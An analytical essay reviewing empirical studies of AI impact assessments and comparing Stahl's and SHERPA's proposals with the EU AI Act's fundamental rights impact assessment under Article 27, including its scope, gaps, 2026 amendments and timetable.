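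In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) did compare answers before and after the assessment. They divided a class of 38 students into teams of three or four, in which each student played a machine learning scientist, a product manager or a user representative. Each team had one 80-minute online session to complete an assessment by Microsoft, the Canadian government or the US federal CIO Council. Half of the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot as a general-purpose tool, and the other half assessed it as an interviewer of job applicants.

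Afterwards, half the students chose a different value as the most urgent for their product. On a five-point scale, their average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32, and the responsibility they assigned to machine learning experts rose from 4.24 to 4.50. Several students raised issues that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses. These results modestly support Stahl's view that an assessment can prompt reflection. Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and since every team filled in a form, they could not rule out that a discussion without one would have had the same effect.

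Five students who had used Microsoft's form named stereotyping among their main concerns, and no other students did. Several who had used the US form worried about children. Both forms include specific questions about these effects, so a general discussion is a less likely explanation here. The forms evidently direct people's attention, which is useful if they cover the right problems and risky if they don't.

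The students' complaints resemble the difficulties in the Human Brain Project. The students knew too little about a product at such an early stage, found the advice on remedies vague, and thought the forms did not suit a general-purpose system. One noticed that the Canadian form includes a question on whether a procedure exists for handling a problem, but any in-house procedure counts, which would suit an organisation that only wants to look responsible.

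Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing an AI Impact Assessment Report Template*, tested the finished report instead of the process. They designed a template with 14 AI practitioners and 6 compliance experts, and used it to write a report on an app for improving meetings. Another 8 practitioners and 5 compliance experts then compared this report with a simpler one, whose structure came from Stahl's review. They rated the new report as more complete and said it covered a broader range of effects, and they rated both reports as easy to use.

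The comparison favoured the new template, since the simpler report contained no list of benefits. Bogucka and colleagues also describe the 8 practitioners as new to the study, but their gender, jobs and years of experience match, one for one, those of the first 8 practitioners who helped design the template. This may be a mistake in the published table, but if they were the same people, they were judging their own work.

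More recent studies mostly test ways of helping the assessors. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) ran ten workshops with 54 participants, comparing teams with and without AI assistance. The assistance improved assessments of a chatbot companion, judged by criteria such as how plausible and how unusual the suggested effects were. It made little difference for software that allocates kidneys for transplant, which Govers and colleagues attribute to the expertise the subject requires. Participants used the AI more to organise ideas and decide what to do than to come up with ideas. The results are encouraging for the tedious parts of an assessment, but they suggest that AI can't yet replace specialists where a mistake could be fatal.

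Two other studies report favourable reactions. In *RiskLens* (2026), 21 participants rated their plans for assessing risk more highly on all 11 dimensions after revising them with a tool that recommends relevant AI incidents. The study had no control group, and people usually prefer their second draft even without such a tool. *Impact Assessment Card* (2025) found that a card summarising the risks and benefits of an AI use helped both lay readers and people who already knew impact assessments well.

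All of these studies asked people who write or read assessments, whereas Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, looked at people affected by an assessed system. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications by risk, and has published its mandatory impact assessment of the system along with a peer review. Das and colleagues compared these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

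The documents emphasise transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but the applicants could not tell how officials reached decisions, so they pieced together explanations from one another's cases. Their experiences depended on where they came from, although the department describes one uniform procedure. Das and colleagues argue that the assessment does not adequately capture the harm of waiting, which can disrupt an applicant's work and family life. Reddit users may not be typical applicants, and their posts cannot show how much of the delay the software caused. Even so, the case shows the gap between impact and harm that Metcalf and colleagues warned about, in a country where the assessment is compulsory and public.

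## Stahl's proposals and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act also makes an impact assessment compulsory, but only for certain users of high-risk AI, starting in December 2027. Stahl and his co-authors barely discuss the Act in their 2023 review. They mention the European Commission's 2021 proposal as a law that might support or require assessments, but leave legal analysis aside. Stahl's views on regulation appear more fully in the recommendations of SHERPA, the EU project he coordinated, and in two pieces he wrote or co-wrote.

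### What SHERPA asked for

SHERPA divided its recommendations into three groups: clear concepts, a knowledge base, and governance. It put AI impact assessment in the knowledge base, along with education and standardisation, and regulation and a European agency under governance. This fits Stahl's argument that assessments prompt people to think, and that other measures hold them to account.

SHERPA wanted the Commission to issue guidance on how to conduct and evaluate impact assessments, how to measure effects, how to determine the level of risk, and which issues to cover. It also admitted that there was no agreement on how to measure risk or compare different consequences, and asked for research on both. That research could take years, but a law that treats high-risk systems differently must identify them from the start. The Act largely avoids this problem by listing high-risk uses, such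 as credit scoring and recruitment, instead of measuring each system's risk.

SHERPA called for a mandatory regulatory framework, enforced before and after deployment and detailed enough for developers and users to know their obligations. It also proposed ways for people to complain and get redress, and limits on uses such as mass biometric surveillance in cities. Impact assessment appears in these proposals only as an example of how to spot risks and abuses, particularly those that affect vulnerable people. SHERPA also warned that high compliance costs for small firms could strengthen the largest technology companies.

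The third proposal was an independent EU agency for AI, which SHERPA outlined in *A European Agency for AI* (2020). The agency would develop common criteria for risk and conformity assessments, run an alert system, propose red lines, and help national authorities coordinate. SHERPA stressed that the agency should not duplicate existing regulators and needed real independence, for example through guaranteed funding. Stahl, Rodrigues and colleagues took up the idea of a new oversight body in *A European Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which reviews AI's ethical and human rights problems and the remedies proposed for them.

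Instead of this agency, the EU has an AI Office inside the Commission and a board of national representatives. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, makes the AI Office the only supervisor of AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, and of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can inspect and fine companies, which is more power than SHERPA's mostly advisory list of tasks implied, but it is less independent than SHERPA wanted. The law promises it "adequate resources", subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

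### Two kinds of assessment

A conformity assessment checks whether a product meets requirements already set in law before anyone sells or uses it, and the product either passes or fails. An impact assessment examines what the product will do to people, which depends on where and how someone uses it.

This difference roughly matches the Act's distinction between a provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses the system in its work. A company that sells credit-scoring software can show that it tested its data and documented the design. But the bank that buys the software decides whether a low score leads to a conversation with an adviser or an automatic refusal.

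The Commission's 2021 proposal relied on conformity assessment. Soon afterwards, in a post for SHERPA titled *Conformity assessment or impact assessment*, Stahl considered the proposal a reasonable attempt to address worries about AI while keeping its benefits. His main criticism was that it focused on whether a provider had procedures for managing data or reporting, and gave little detail on what those procedures should achieve. He also asked how anyone could prove that a dataset contains no errors, and what it means for a person to oversee a highly complex system. ALTAI, which does include questions about consequences, played only a small part in the proposal.

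Stahl acknowledged that the Commission might be leaving the consequences to other laws, such as data protection and product liability. He thought one could still argue that impact assessments are needed to supplement conformity assessments.

The contrast is a little too sharp. As Stahl himself notes, the proposal required providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, which they can hardly do without thinking about consequences. The more convincing reason for a second assessment is that a provider knows too little about its customers. It can test how often the credit software misjudges applicants, but it can't know what each bank will do with the scores.

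### What the Act requires

The Act as adopted in 2024 contains both kinds of assessment. Article 43 makes the provider responsible for the conformity assessment. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider checks its own system. An outside body may have to check biometric systems, and products such as medical devices follow the procedures in their own safety laws. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*, the market surveillance authority, the public authority that enforces the Act, carries out any required outside check of systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions will use.

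Under the text published by the Council of the European Union, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A bank that buys scoring software and rebrands it could therefore have to carry out both assessments.

The second assessment is the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, three groups must carry one out before they first use an Annex III system:

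- public bodies;
- private organisations that provide public services;
- anyone who uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

Systems for critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, are exempt.

The deployer must describe the process in which it will use the system, and how long and how often it will do so. It must identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account what the provider has disclosed. It must also describe how humans will oversee the system and what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and complaint procedures. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority on a template from the AI Office.

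Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers following the code must allocate four responsibilities for these risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

### Article 27 beside the generic process

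Article 27 covers much of the process that Stahl and his co-authors drew from the 38 assessments, though often in less depth:

| Step in the generic process | Article 27, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Plan and owners | The deployer describes its planned use, but need not name an owner or state the benefits |
| Social impact | The law decides who must do an assessment |
| Stakeholders | The deployer identifies affected groups, with no duty to consult them |
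| Existing templates | The AI Office supplies one, and deployers can rely on earlier assessments in similar cases |
| Issues and metrics | The deployer identifies specific risks of harm, with no duty to measure them |
| Existing procedures | The deployer can reuse parts of its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) |
| Data collection | None, though Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and keep logs |
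| Mitigation and action plan | Human oversight, and measures in case a risk materialises |
| Publication | The results go to the authority |
| Monitoring | The deployer updates the assessment if it considers the information out of date |

In the second row, the Act improves on the generic process, which lets an organisation decide that its system has no social impact. Most respondents to the ALTAI survey excluded themselves in much the same way. A deployer can still misread the Act, but it cannot avoid Article 27 just because it thinks its system is harmless.

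The match on mitigation is weaker than the table suggests. Apart from human oversight, the only mitigation Article 27 requires the deployer to describe is what it will do once a risk has materialised. A benefits office could promise a good complaints procedure for people whose payments it wrongly stops, without explaining how it will avoid such mistakes. Like the generic process, Article 27 does not require the deployer to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 26 does require a deployer to suspend a system that is already running if the deployer has reason to think that using it as instructed may present certain serious risks.

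The Act's most important omission is **consultation**, which the generic process includes throughout. Recital 96, in the Act's preamble, suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate, but a recital creates no duty. A deployer can therefore list "disabled applicants" as an affected group without speaking to any of them.

**Publication** is only partly required. Article 27 does not require it, but Article 49 and Annex VIII require public authorities to enter a summary of their findings in an EU database, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. Those exceptions affect some of the people with most to lose. For instance, a European version of Canada's visa software would need a FRIA, but applicants could not look up even a summary of it. Banks and insurers do not have to register a summary either.

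The Act also provides for **sanctions**, which few of the 38 assessments had. Article 99, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, requires member states to set penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. But Article 27 is not among the duties for which the Act sets maximum fines, and each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities. Public authorities are the largest group of organisations that must do a FRIA, so the penalties could be weak where they matter most.

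It is less clear whether the market surveillance authority is the kind of outside "forum" that Metcalf and colleagues call for. It can enforce the Act, but Article 27 does not require it to approve an assessment or even reply to one. The 2026 amendments let national bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documents through the authority when their work requires it. This is probably the best route to independent scrutiny, but someone must first suspect a problem.

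### Too narrow or too burdensome

Article 27 leaves out many systems that the Act considers high-risk. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but an ordinary private employer does not have to assess its effects on applicants' rights. The breast cancer software in the review's example would probably be exempt too. EU law would normally treat it as a medical device, and Article 27 applies only to systems that are high-risk because of Annex III, so even a public hospital would not have to carry out a FRIA.

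One can defend the narrow scope because people usually cannot choose another tax office or immigration service, and being refused credit or insurance can do lasting damage. Private employers still have to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. These duties are useful, but they do not require an employer to consider, before using the system, whom it might disadvantage. A job applicant may also have little choice if many employers buy the same software.

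Mantelero (2025), whose work focuses on human rights assessments, argues that the Act needs a more coherent framework that combines its various assessments and better defines the FRIA's scope and criteria. Mantelero favours a "lean" design that combines expert evaluation with the participation of affected people. A lean design and participation conflict somewhat, since consultation is often the slowest part of an assessment. They are compatible if the form is short and the deployer uses the time saved to consult people.

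In *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, Mantelero (2026) advises researchers on EU-funded projects on how to combine a FRIA with an ethics assessment and what part participation should play. The note is not official EU guidance. It might have helped Stahl and Leach, who skipped the rights assessment meant to precede ALTAI.

Another objection is that a FRIA may miss some of the rights and people affected. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, argue that the effects of AI may go beyond the 23 rights that the Act identifies. They also focus on intersectionality, the way disadvantages can combine. A deployer that lists women and migrants as separate groups could overlook a risk that falls mainly on migrant women. Article 27 allows a more careful analysis, but an official completing the form in a hurry may well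 not attempt one.

The assessments are also hard to do. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights examined the problems in a report based on 38 interviews with suppliers, users and experts in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact*.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* partly answers the complaint that Article 27 requires too little. It presents the FRIA as a minimum standard, which would leave national authorities free to examine a system more strictly before they use it. Providers' duties, by contrast, are the same across the EU so that companies can sell their systems in every member state. If this is right, a city council could consult residents and publish its full assessment without waiting for a change in EU law, though this would help mainly where the authority already wants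 to do more.

The opposite complaint is that the Act requires too much. In the amending law, the European Parliament and Council state that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national authorities were not ready on time. They therefore postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, and they maintain that the changes do not reduce protection.

Late standards are a good reason to postpone conformity assessments, because providers need to know what their products must satisfy. They are a weaker reason to postpone the FRIA, because a benefits office, for example, can describe its own procedures and work out who depends on its payments without a technical standard. However, it also needs information from the provider, whose duty to supply it starts on the same date. The EU could have required the FRIA earlier, but the first assessments would have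 been less detailed.

The change to Article 27 is modest. Under the original text, a FRIA was to "complement" a DPIA that already met some of the same obligations. The deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them into the FRIA, and the template must allow for this. This should save some repetition, but organisations may copy more than is relevant. For example, evidence that a bank handles an applicant's data lawfully and securely does not show that its decision to refuse a loan is fair.

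### The timetable in December 2026

The legislators finished only just in time. The amendments appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), nine days before the FRIA and most other high-risk duties were due to apply. The main dates are now:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
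| 2 August 2026 | Original start of the FRIA duty |
| 2 December 2027 | New start of the FRIA and other duties for Annex III systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New start of the duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The delay for Annex III systems is 16 months, but it could last much longer for some systems. The Act exempts high-risk systems that were already on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. The amending law's preamble extends this exemption to later copies of the same model. A bank that first installs a credit-scoring model in 2029 might therefore not need a FRIA if the provider sold the same, unchanged model to someone else in 2027.

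This makes some sense for a conformity assessment, since the product is the same. It makes much less sense for an impact assessment, because the second bank may have different customers and use the scores differently. Stahl's ecosystem argument applies particularly well to this case.

The template is still a draft, which the AI Office developed with input from the Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission published it for comment on 16 November 2026, as announced in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Its questions follow the order of Article 27, and a draft notice explains who must do an assessment, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. The final version will also be available as an online tool.

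This gives SHERPA part of the guidance it wanted, though several years later and for only one type of assessment. The Commission also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December 2026. The trial could provide better evidence than the ALTAI survey did, because the participants will be organisations that must eventually complete the form and know how they intend to use the system. But they will be volunteers, and probably more willing than most to take the questions seriously.
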